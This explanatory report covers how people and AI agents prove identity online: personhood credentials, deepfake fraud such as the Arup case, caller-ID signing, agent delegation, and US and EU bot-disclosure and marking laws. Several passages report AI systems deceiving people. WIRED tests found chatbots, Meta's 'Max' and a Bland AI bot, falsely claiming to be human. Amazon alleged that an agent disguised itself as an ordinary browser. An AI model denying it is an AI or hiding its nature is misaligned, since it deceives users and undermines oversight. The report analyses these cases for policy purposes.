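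Proving you are human may not stay optional for long. Adler and colleagues expect that if trustworthy people verify their AI agents, others will start to distrust unverified agents. People who don't verify themselves could come to be distrusted in the same way. Adler and colleagues recommend that sites require credentials only for extra features, which would at least keep basic services open to everyone.

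### The power of issuers

An issuer can refuse someone a credential or choose which websites may accept its credentials. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents and then dismiss their posts as the work of bots. *The Orb's Eye*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could gain a worldwide system for tracking people.

An issuer could also invent people. If it added 100,000 false keys to its list, its bots would pass every check, and unlinkability would make them hard to trace. A public list offers one safeguard, because outsiders can compare the number of keys with the number of adults. Seven million keys in a state with five million adults would look suspicious, but 100,000 false keys among four million real ones would not stand out.

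Adler and colleagues propose competition among issuers, along with oversight. If people have a choice of issuers, no single one can shut them out, and websites can drop an issuer that proves dishonest. For oversight, they call for outside audits, published code and perhaps an international body like the one that coordinates internet domain names. Audits seem the most important of these measures, since competition alone could reward the issuer with the laxest checks.

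### Loss of anonymity

People may stop speaking freely if they have to enrol before they can post, even if nobody can trace what they write. Few of them can check the cryptography themselves. A website could also use the credential as a pretext for identifying users, for instance by telling them to upload a passport to "renew" it. Duffy, a digital identity specialist quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*, worries about "latent surveillance" built into widely used login services and wants legal protection as well as good design.

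Proponents reply that the realistic alternative is worse, because if bots overwhelm websites, many will demand a passport or driving licence, which reveals who each user is. China's government had already proposed a national system tying online activity to legal identities when Adler and colleagues published their paper. A personhood credential reveals very little compared with an ID. But people can still open accounts under invented names on much of the internet, and with a credential they would also have to enrol with an issuer and trust it.

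Today someone can discuss football under one name and an abusive marriage under another on the same forum. Even if the cryptography worked perfectly, a rule of one account per person would force them to combine the two or give one up. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could allow each person three accounts that it can't link to each other. Maria's phone could calculate separate codes for "forum 1", "forum 2" and "forum 3". The operator who wants 5,000 accounts would still need the help of almost 1,700 people.

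## How can you check that you face a particular person or that person's AI agent?

If someone who sounds like your sister or your boss asks for money, the best check available to nearly everyone is to hang up and call them on a number you already have. Newer checks confirm narrower things, such as a phone number, a messaging account or a legal name. EU countries are supposed to offer everyone a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, but almost all will miss that deadline. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping for their owners, can now prove to some websites which company runs them and what their owner has allowed, but they do so only if the people behind them want them to.

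### The Arup fraud

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a "confidential transaction". The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

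Dezeen reported that the money went to five Hong Kong bank accounts and that the employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images but said they had not compromised its internal systems (University of Hong Kong's *UK engineering firm Arup falls victim to £20m deepfake scam*). The company declined to confirm the size of the loss, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*.

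The same criminals controlled every familiar face on the call, so seeing several colleagues was no better evidence than seeing one, even though it feels more convincing. One call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud before any money moved.

Official figures don't isolate fraud that uses cloned voices or faces. The FBI first counted AI-related crime in its report on 2025, which lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion for all online crime (KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026)). PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that these complaints contained references to AI, so the total also covers scams in which a chatbot only wrote the messages. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

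Losses in the categories closest to the Arup case are much smaller. "Distress" scams, in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in an emergency, cost victims just over $5 million, according to the cybersecurity site SecureWorld. Businesses lost more than $30 million to scammers who impersonated their contacts with AI-written emails and cloned voices (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

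The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. iTnews reports that victims lost $8.6 billion to investment scams of all kinds, and infers that most of them didn't recognise AI's role. Some surely didn't, but many of those scams may not have involved AI, so we can't use the gap between that total and the FBI's AI figure to estimate how much the FBI missed.

### Calling back and agreed phrases

Calling back works because it moves the conversation to a channel that the fraudster didn't choose. It shows that whoever answers controls that number now. The number has to come from your own contacts or a company directory, because one given in the message could be the fraudster's.

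The call can fail if a criminal has taken over the number, such as by persuading a phone company to move it to a new SIM card. More often, people never make the call. The fraudster says the matter is secret, there is no time, or the phone is broken and this is a new number. A company can protect its staff from this pressure by requiring the call for large payments, whoever seems to be asking.

A family or an office can also agree on a phrase that a caller must say. Someone who has only cloned a person's voice won't know the phrase. This check costs nothing and works on any phone, even when a relative is calling from a stranger's number.

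The family's secret phrase has to be one that nobody could find on social media, and the person who receives a request should ask for it without giving hints. Otherwise a fraudster can ring your daughter in your voice, ask her to remind you of the phrase, and then ring you in hers. Once anyone has said the phrase to a possible impostor, the family needs a new one. People also forget phrases they never use, and a frightened parent may not want to quiz a child who seems to be crying. In either case, the parent can still call the child back.

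### What a verified caller ID means

Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the phone they are calling, which is known as spoofing. US phone companies make this harder with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts the call onto the network signs a short record containing the caller's number, its own name and a grade from A to C. The company that delivers the call checks the signature with a public key.

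The grade, called an attestation, describes what the first phone company knows about its customer. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), sets out the three grades in its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The last column below comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls received by phone companies that use TransNexus software.

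| Grade | What the phone company vouches for | Share that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but hasn't verified the right to use the number | 3.8% |
| C | It can't vouch for either, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

Robocalls (automated calls) made up 3.2% of all calls, so an A grade only about halved the odds that a call was a robocall. Grades would be more informative if phone companies awarded them honestly. The FCC cites industry data in which 48% of illegal calls carried an A. It also cites a bankers' association that looked at 12,900 calls spoofing the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half of the calls had an A or a B.

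In the best-known case, the phone company Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that carried a deepfake of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The system's governing body can revoke a phone company's permission to sign calls, but it told the FCC that the only permanent revocations it had made on its own initiative were for failing to pay fees or supply revenue data. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter grading standards and more active policing.

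Even when assigned correctly, an A grade shows only that the caller has the right to use the number. A fraudster who calls from his own phone with a cloned voice therefore qualifies for an A. The system is useful mainly when a call appears to come from a number you know, and then only if the phone company signed it. In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls in TransNexus's data arrived with a signature, and 33.8% had an A. The system doesn't work on older, non-internet phone networks.

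Ordinary people can't do much with the grades directly. Phone companies use them to help decide which calls to block or label, and the person who answers may see a "verified" sign or nothing at all. In October 2025, the FCC proposed that phone companies that show customers a sign of an A grade should also have to show the caller's verified identity. That would help with calls from a bank, if someone had actually checked the name.

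### Keys in messaging apps

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp can give much stronger evidence about a person you already know. Each account has a private key on the owner's phone and a matching public key. The app uses two people's public keys to calculate a code, which Signal calls a safety number. The two people can compare their codes when they meet, usually by scanning a QR code on each other's screen.

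If the codes match, nobody is intercepting messages between the two accounts, and later messages come from the account your friend was using when you met. A fraudster who copies your friend's name and photo will have a different key, so a cloned voice won't help him much inside the app unless he also gets into your friend's account.

The check fails if someone steals an unlocked phone or tricks its owner into linking another device to the account. In Signal, linking a computer doesn't change the safety number, so friends get no warning. They get one when the owner reinstalls the app or starts afresh on a new phone. Most of these warnings have harmless causes, so people learn to ignore them, and they may also ignore one caused by an attacker who has taken over the owner's phone number.

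Anyone with the app can do this for free, though few people bother. You also have to do it before the emergency, and it can't help with someone you have never met.

### Face checks on video calls

People sometimes ask a caller to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of their face, because these movements distort the picture in cruder face-swapping software. A visible glitch is a good reason to end the call, but a smooth picture proves little because better software may handle the movements. A person who has seen this advice may also trust the caller more after a smooth picture than before. Seeing what looked like his colleagues' faces made the Arup employee more trusting.

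Software can make a stricter check by comparing the caller's face with a picture taken at enrolment, as it does for the World ID badge on Zoom. But a fraudster can use a "virtual camera", a program that feeds generated video into the call as though it came from a webcam. The software must therefore also confirm that the pictures came from a real camera, which is easier on a locked-down phone than on an ordinary computer.

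A successful match shows that the enrolled person's face was there at that moment. To know whose face it is, you also need a reliable record of the name, such as an employer's staff list. World's Zoom service is for business customers, so someone who gets a video call from a supposed nephew can't simply turn it on.

### Where the EU wallet stands

A digital identity wallet lets people use their existing government identity records from their phones. The EU version is a voluntary app that can hold an identity card, a driving licence or an education record. The holder can send a service only the details it needs, along with proof that they came from the state.

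EU law gave member states until 24 December 2026 to provide a digital identity wallet. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 had done so and the other 24 would be late. On 2 December, a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Wallets are now likely to arrive in the first half of 2027.

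The counts vary partly because an app can be available before it is a complete, approved EU wallet. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the wallet company iGrant.io, listed three wallets in production on 26 October. According to the tracker, Denmark's app was live but didn't yet offer all the functions of an EU wallet.

The wallets are delayed partly because the European Commission hasn't finished the rules for certifying them. Some countries also started late. Estonia, which has had digital identity cards for decades, invited bids to build its wallet only in May 2026 and expected to need about a year to sign a contract (RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*). Making the wallets work across borders is another problem. In tests described by Biometric Update, 74% of 570 trials between participants'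 systems succeeded, but only 44% of 101 trials against the EU's reference software did.

Germany plans to launch its digital wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with only the digital identity card. Leisegang (2026), in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*, reports that the country's cybersecurity agency expected to publish its security requirements just days before the wallet was due, and that the government might postpone the launch.

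Security specialists also object to the way the German wallet proves that data are genuine. With the existing electronic identity card, a service can trust the data because they arrive over a secure connection. The wallet will instead send digitally signed data, Leisegang explains. The signature remains valid when the data are copied, so thieves who steal a company's customer records may be able to prove to buyers that the names and birth dates are real.

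When it works, a wallet gives better evidence of a legal name than any other check here. It shows that someone with the right phone and the means to unlock it approved the request. A thief with both would pass, and so would a victim whom a fraudster had persuaded to approve the request. You also can't tell from a name whether a stranger called Anna Schmidt is the Anna Schmidt you went to school with.

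Wallets will at first help organisations more than private individuals. Public services must accept them from the end of 2026, and some private companies, such as banks and telecoms companies, from the end of 2027. A service that wants to check wallets must first register in its own country, according to an official summary on EUR-Lex. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) also requires that one person's wallet be able to authenticate another's. You could then ask someone to prove their name to you directly, but you would both need a wallet, and the apps would have to make this easy enough to do during a worrying conversation.

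### How an AI agent can sign its requests

All these checks assume that a person wants to prove who they are. People increasingly send an AI agent instead, and the hotel or shop dealing with the agent may want to know whose it is.

Bots that identify themselves to websites have traditionally done so with a line of text naming the software. Any other program can copy that line. Sites also keep lists of the internet addresses that a company's bots use, but those addresses change, and several customers of a cloud service may share one.

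Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that the internet company Cloudflare has promoted, replaces the copied name with a signature. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a known address on its own website. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs a few details, including the website it is contacting and the time the signature expires, and sends the signature with a pointer to the public key. The website fetches the key and checks that the signature matches.

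The signature includes the destination, so a dishonest shop can't reuse it to pose as the agent at a bank. The short expiry time limits reuse at the same shop. A successful check shows which company's key signed the request. It doesn't show who the customer is or whether the customer agreed to the purchase, and the website's operator still has to decide whether to trust the company.

### Giving an agent limited authority

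*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, argues that when a customer uses an AI agent, the website should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has allowed it to do what it is trying to do.

Suppose Maria wants an agent to book a hotel by Friday for no more than €400. She could give it her password, but then it could do anything she can. Under South and colleagues' proposal, she signs in with a service where she already has an account and approves a separate digital permission for the agent. One credential identifies Maria, another identifies the agent, and a third connects the two and limits the agent to booking a hotel within her budget and deadline. The hotel's website checks all three before accepting the booking.

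This builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a scheduling app read their calendar. South and colleagues say that delegation to agents needn't work very differently, though agents need more care because they act on their own. A thief who steals Maria's permission can use it only for hotel bookings of up to €400 each, and only until Friday. Maria can also cancel the permission without changing her password.

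According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of this research, the records support a decision, but the services receiving the requests must still enforce it. An agent with a €400 limit might make a €390 booking on each of three websites. Each booking would appear permitted, although the total exceeds the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a central record of authority for organisations. Before each purchase, the system checks both the limit per transaction and the running total, sets the amount aside, and only then issues a single-use credential.

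Agents may also delegate tasks to other agents. Cryptography can ensure that the second agent never gets more authority than the first had, but according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an AI model may choose what authority to request in the first place. If Maria says "somewhere nice near the conference" and the model turns that into a limit of €4,000, the system will enforce the wrong limit. Cancelling permission also gets harder, because an agent that works for several people should lose the authority Maria gave it but keep what the others gave it.

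A spending limit doesn't prevent bad purchases within that limit. If a fake hotel website tricks the agent into paying €390 for a room that doesn't exist, Maria will lose the money even though the permission is valid.

### What an ID for an AI system would record

A signature can show which company runs an agent, but someone harmed by the agent may need to know more. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with a model. They compare this to aircraft, where an identifier refers to one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type.

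The ID would let people who deal with the agent find out whether the underlying system has certain safety certifications, whom to investigate after an incident, and whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning agent. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile for agents that can do a lot of harm, such as those that move money or contact real people.

An ID of this kind could help a bank find the responsible party after a fraud, but it wouldn't prevent the fraud by itself. Its information, like a caller-ID grade, is only as reliable as the company that supplies it. A detailed ID could also expose what Maria has been doing if several websites compared their records of the same agent, so each session's ID would have to reveal no more about her than the task requires.

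### Who has adopted these schemes

Payments have attracted the most activity, probably because merchants and banks lose money when they can't tell who authorised a purchase. *Provable Authority* describes three industry protocols. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's consent in a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the purchase, so nobody can change a €40 order to €400 without invalidating the signature. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a common procedure for agents at the checkout. Visa's protocol lets merchants check that an agent is genuine.

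The details are still changing. For example, a valid mandate could cause trouble if someone submitted it twice at almost the same moment. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that prevents this by adding a rule to Google's protocol so that each mandate works only once.

OpenAI signs the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare can check such signatures for the many websites that use its services. Someone who builds an agent at home with an open-weight model can sign its requests too, but website operators who don't know the owner have little reason to give the agent access. This could favour agents from a few large companies.

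World has released a set of tools called AgentKit, which lets people link their agents to their World ID so that a website can see that a unique human is behind an agent. A ticket seller could then allow four tickets per person, however many agents that person runs. But a hotel needs Maria's name and the limits she set, and AgentKit provides neither. Someone could also rent out their World ID, as with any proof of personhood.

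These tools let websites check agents, but they do very little for a person whom an agent contacts. If Maria's agent phones a restaurant or emails her landlord, the recipient usually has no signature to check and must either believe the agent or call Maria.

### Agents that don't declare themselves

Signed requests, delegated permissions and IDs identify agents whose owners and makers want them to be identifiable. But an agent can also open an ordinary browser on Maria's computer, where she is already signed in, and click the same buttons she would. The website then receives her usual login from her usual device. The website can look for odd behaviour, such as a long form completed in two seconds, but the agent can fill in the form more slowly.

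Makers of agents have a commercial reason not to declare them, because some websites block declared agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. If websites treated declared agents no worse than people, more agents would probably declare themselves, but the websites would lose some control over prices, advertising and stock.

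Websites can require a fresh check that the agent can't complete alone before each of their most sensitive actions. A bank might ask Maria to approve each large transfer with a face scan or her digital wallet. This works for a few transfers a month, but few people would put up with it for every message or purchase. A busy person may also approve requests without reading them.

In private conversation, even the strongest check on a named person does not show whether that person or their AI agent wrote a message. If Maria lets an agent answer her Signal messages on a linked computer, the safety number stays the same for a friend who once scanned her code. The friend can be fairly sure that the messages come from Maria's account, but will have to ask Maria, in person or on a call, whether she wrote them.

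## Do laws that make bots identify themselves work?

An AI agent that doesn't declare itself can look just like its owner, so some governments now require the companies behind bots to tell people what they are dealing with. These laws give honest companies a clear rule but do little to stop people who want to deceive. California's SB 1001, the first such law in the United States, has been in force since July 2019 and seems to have no reported cases. Most newer laws are easier to enforce because they don't require proof of intent, but several took effect only in 2026 or aren't yet in force.

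### California's 2019 law

SB 1001, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids people to use a bot online with the intent to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity. To violate the law, they must also intend to deceive the Californian about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot avoids liability. The National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) incorrectly describes the law as requiring every bot to identify itself.

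The law therefore doesn't cover a bot that befriends lonely people or spreads medical rumours unless its operator is also after money or votes. It also doesn't cover an AI agent that phones people, because it applies only to online communication, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The law exempts the service providers of online platforms, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), so it doesn't require social networks to look for bots.

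Intent to deceive is often hard to prove, as DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) points out. Few companies will put such an intent in writing, and a company that gave its chatbot a human name can say it did so to seem friendly.

California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but the law doesn't expressly let individuals sue. Courts probably wouldn't let them, according to an analysis published by ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers. The analysis cites the legislature's estimate that enforcement would cost the state tens of thousands of dollars, less than one full-time lawyer would cost. For comparison, Meta took action against 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last three months of 2024.

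The lack of reported cases is not evidence that the law works, because it could mean either that companies comply or that nobody has the time and evidence to show that they don't.

In 2025 California's legislators considered a much broader bill, AB 410. It would have required any bot that could pass for a person to identify itself in its first message and answer truthfully when asked, or face a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a committee has held it since 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025).

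### What triggers the duty in later laws

Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are talking to a human or an AI. The business is safe from penalties if the AI identifies itself at the start of the conversation and throughout it. Licensed professionals, such as doctors, must disclose the AI without being asked when the conversation involves health data, legal advice or something equally sensitive.

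Utah's rule is weak because people ask only if they are already suspicious. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) protects people who suspect nothing by requiring a clear notice whenever a business uses a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Nobody has to show that the business meant to mislead or that any customer was misled. The law doesn't specify when the notice must appear. New Jersey requires one at the start, but only for selling or advertising merchandise and real estate, according to DLA Piper.

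Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing personal relationships, often require repeated notices. New York requires one at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Connecticut and Washington have similar rules, with hourly notices for minors, as the law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* explains.

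California's companion law, SB 243, is looser than New York's, under which adult users see a notice every day. SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), its reminders every three hours apply only to users the company knows to be minors. An adult in California who uses an app that is plainly an AI product may therefore never see a notice.

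By contrast, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems to inform people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot that the public can use does not. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

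People have a poor record at recognising AI in text chats, so few companies could argue under the legal tests in Maine and the EU that a chatbot with a human persona is obviously artificial. A company with a voice agent has a better argument for now, but it will weaken as the voices improve.

The EU guidelines also cover AI agents that contact people on someone's behalf. If Maria's agent phones a restaurant, it should disclose that it is an AI and that it is acting for Maria. A provider can't always know in advance whom an agent will deal with, so the Commission wants agents to disclose that they are AI whenever they are reasonably likely to interact with a human.

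| Law | When people must get a notice | In force since | Penalties and who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | When someone uses a bot to deceive for a sale or a vote | 1 July 2019 | Attorney general, up to $2,500 per violation |
| Utah | When a consumer clearly asks | 7 May 2025 | Consumer protection division, up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | When a reasonable consumer could be misled | September 2025 | Same as for other unfair trade practices |
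| New York, companions | At the start and every three hours | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general, up to $15,000 per day |
| California, companions | When a reasonable person would be misled | 1 January 2026 | People whom a violation has injured can sue |
| EU, Article 50(1) | At the start, unless the AI is obvious | 2 August 2026 | Public authorities, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
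| Washington, companions | At the start and every three hours | Starts 1 January 2027 | Consumers can sue for their losses |

Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October 2026. Oregon's will take effect on the same day as Washington's, and Idaho's and Nebraska's will take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed laws on consumer-facing chatbots by June 2026. Some of these laws, including Idaho's and Nebraska's, cover any public AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, not only companion chatbots.

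The maximum penalties would matter to most companies. In New York, the maximum for a year of violations would be about $5.5 million. The EU limit for a large company is the higher of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

Private lawsuits could make up for a lack of public enforcement, but people usually need to show harm. California requires an "injury in fact". Oregon lets users claim $1,000 per violation if they suffered an "ascertainable loss". A court may not recognize any loss when someone has spent a month confiding in a bot and feels foolish. In the EU, anyone who has reason to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, but the authorities decide what to do about it.

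### One sales chatbot under three laws

Suppose a furniture shop's website has an AI chatbot called Emma, shown with a photograph of a smiling woman. Daniel chats with Emma about sofas and buys one. Everything Emma tells him about the sofa is true, but nothing on the page says that Emma is an AI, and Daniel never asks.

California probably couldn't prove that the shop violated SB 1001. A prosecutor would have to show that the shop wanted Daniel to think Emma was human, and that it meant to deceive him about the content of the conversation. The shop would reply that the information about the sofa was accurate. The case would be stronger if the shop had told Emma to claim that she had the same sofa at home and that her children loved it.

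In Utah the shop had no duty to disclose because Daniel didn't ask. A question such as "Where are you based, Emma?" might not be clear enough to trigger the duty. If he had asked whether Emma was a real person and Emma had said yes, the shop would have broken the law. Utah doesn't allow a business to defend itself against a consumer protection violation by blaming the AI.

In the EU, Daniel should have received a notice no later than Emma's first message. The human name and photograph make it less obvious that Emma is an AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, calling a chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions isn't enough. A hidden watermark in Emma's replies wouldn't count either, since Daniel couldn't see it.

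| | California, SB 1001 | Utah | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel never asks | Legal unless the shop meant to deceive him | Legal | Illegal |
| Emma says she is human when he asks | Strong evidence of intent, but not enough alone | Illegal | Illegal |
| An employee checks and sends every reply | Probably legal | Probably legal | Legal if the checks are genuine |

EU law makes the chatbot's provider responsible for the notice. The provider is the software supplier if the shop bought Emma ready-made, or the shop if it developed Emma itself. Maine would also require a notice, but from the shop, because its law applies to whoever uses the chatbot to do business. The EU can put notices on thousands of websites by regulating one supplier. But regulators may find it harder to act against a shop that hides the supplier's notice, since Article 50(1) places no duty on that shop.

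### Do chatbots admit to being AI?

A notice at the start of a chat is easy to provide and check. The website can show a banner, or ordinary software can send a fixed first message before the AI model writes anything, and an inspector only has to open the chat to see it. A truthful answer later in the conversation is harder to guarantee because it depends on the model, which may follow its persona instead.

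*WIRED* tested several systems in 2024, with very different results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes *WIRED*'s tests of Meta's AI characters. One of them, Max, looked like a famous chef. When a reporter asked whether Max was an AI, it replied that it was "the real deal" and said "No AI here". It continued to deny being an AI when the reporter insisted. Yet Meta had put "AI by Meta" under the character's picture and included a disclaimer that AI generated the messages.

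*WIRED* also tried a customer service bot from the company Bland AI in a pretend call from a dermatologist's office to a teenage patient. Testers easily got the bot to claim it was human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). The bot promised that the patient wouldn't know she was talking to an AI, then backed down when the testers asked it to consider its ethical standards. OpenAI's voice bot consistently denied being human and didn't pose as one in a similar role-play.

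The difference between the OpenAI and Bland bots shows that companies can make honest answers more likely. But these were a few tests by journalists on 2024 systems, so they don't show how often chatbots lie, and 2026 models may behave differently. The tests also predate every law in the table except SB 1001, so they can't show whether the newer laws have helped.

Capable models can keep up a human persona when told to, as GPT-4.5 did in Jones and Bergen's experiment. A company could give its sales chatbot similar instructions.

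Max shows why a law needs to cover both the notice and the chatbot's answers. A New York operator could give the required notice every three hours while its chatbot denied being an AI in between. The EU guidelines call for disclosure whenever someone asks about the AI's nature or seems confused about it, so Max's denials would be a problem there despite the label. An earlier version of Washington State's law, *SHB 2225*, required operators to prevent companion chatbots from claiming to be human, even when asked. The enacted law requires "reasonable measures", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). This is more realistic, since no company can promise that a language model will never say a particular thing, but it leaves unclear how much testing is reasonable.

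To test these laws properly, researchers would need to send the same questions to a large sample of chatbots and phone agents before and after a law takes effect. Comparing states with and without a law at one point in time could miss its effect, because companies may find it simpler to show the same notice everywhere. Researchers would also need a list of bots that doesn't depend on the bots identifying themselves, or they would leave out the ones that break the law.

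### Free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to AB 410 because it covered all bots rather than only malicious or deceptive ones. It argued that this would violate the US First Amendment, which protects free speech and can also protect people from being forced to speak. People write and run bots, including sophisticated ones, and a program that answers common questions with prewritten replies is delivering its author's words.

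In its analysis, the Assembly committee responds that a bot's words are less closely linked to a human when a model composes them. It cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that AI has no more free-speech rights than a toaster, though restrictions on AI can still violate the rights of people who use it. In a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. The committee adds that a bot can talk about anything once it has identified itself, and that US courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements.

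This answer seems good for Emma, who sells sofas. It is less convincing for a satirist who spends weeks shaping a model to express her own political views, and whose joke depends on readers not immediately knowing what it is. The committee accepts that the bill might affect free-speech rights when a bot closely follows a human's message.

SB 1001 avoids most of these cases because it covers only deception meant to make a sale or influence a vote. Its narrow wording makes the law hard to enforce but also easier to defend in court.

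### Anonymity

Oakland Privacy, a Californian campaign group, fears that broad bot laws could harm people who need to speak anonymously. It expects whistleblowers to use bots one day. Bots can also help the public without deceiving anyone. One Oakland Privacy member, for example, built a bot that posted a notice on Twitter whenever local councils planned to discuss surveillance technology.

A bot can say "I am a bot" without saying who runs it, so the notice itself takes away little anonymity. Enforcement is riskier because an anonymous person accused of running an undeclared bot may have to reveal their identity to clear their name. Even a personhood credential wouldn't settle the accusation, because it doesn't show who wrote the posts.

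Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents should also name the person they act for. A restaurant has good reason to know who booked a table. But a tenant who uses an agent to ask a landlord about an illegal eviction might prefer to stay anonymous, as she could if she made the call herself.

### Accounts that mix human and AI replies

Many accounts are run partly by people and partly by software. SB 1001 defines a bot as an automated account where a person is behind none, or almost none, of the posts. An operator who writes a third of the posts and leaves the rest to AI could argue that the law doesn't apply. Utah's definition covers AI that works with "limited or no human oversight", and the amended AB 410 would have exempted bots that didn't operate autonomously.

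Such exemptions are sensible. A support worker who asks an AI for a draft, corrects it and sends it is responsible for the message, and a notice saying "You are talking to an AI" would be wrong. The same is true of a person who speaks through an AI voice because of a medical condition.

But a company could pay someone to click "send" without reading. A worker who approves 300 replies an hour has 12 seconds to read each customer's question and check the reply. The EU guidelines try to prevent this by requiring a notice on an AI reply unless a human has properly reviewed and sent it, and that human must be the main person the customer is dealing with. The possibility that a human could intervene isn't enough. If a chat switches between AI and staff, only the AI's replies need a notice.

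This rule is good in principle, but the customer can't see whether anyone read the reply. To check, an inspector would need the company's records, such as how long employees spent on each message and how often they changed the draft.

### Operators who ignore the law

A fraudster who already risks prison won't identify his bot just to avoid a $2,500 fine. He may also be abroad, and he can avoid providers that build in a notice by running an open-weight model himself. The Assembly committee concedes that bad actors probably won't disclose their bots, but argues that notices from honest companies would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. That is plausible, but people might also learn to trust anyone who doesn't show a notice.

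Prosecutors also don't need a bot law to go after fraud. US consumer protection law already bans deceptive business practices, and the law firm DLA Piper says this can require a company to disclose a chatbot if customers wouldn't expect one and the information could affect their choices. Under Maine's law, the state no longer has to prove that customers cared. This helps most against ordinary businesses that want customers to believe their chatbot is human, but that can be found and have a reputation and money to lose.

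Someone has to check that even these businesses comply. California's attorney general announced in 2025 that the office would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). Such staff could open a few hundred shopping sites, ask each chatbot whether it is human, and keep the answers as evidence. To enforce SB 1001, they would still have to prove what the company intended.

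## What do marking laws require, and whom do they miss?

A notice in a chat window informs only the person in that chat. People share text, pictures and recordings outside the chat, so some governments require AI output itself to carry a signal. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI providers to put software-readable marks in most of their systems' output and organisations to put visible labels on deepfakes. These duties do not apply to a private person who posts a deepfake, a platform that strips the mark, or a developer who releases only a model's parameters. China's rules cover platforms and people who post, and forbid malicious removal of marks.

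### What providers must mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it, and to give people a way to detect the mark. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a mark that nobody can check doesn't satisfy the law. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people use the output in the EU, although incidental or unforeseeable use isn't enough by itself.

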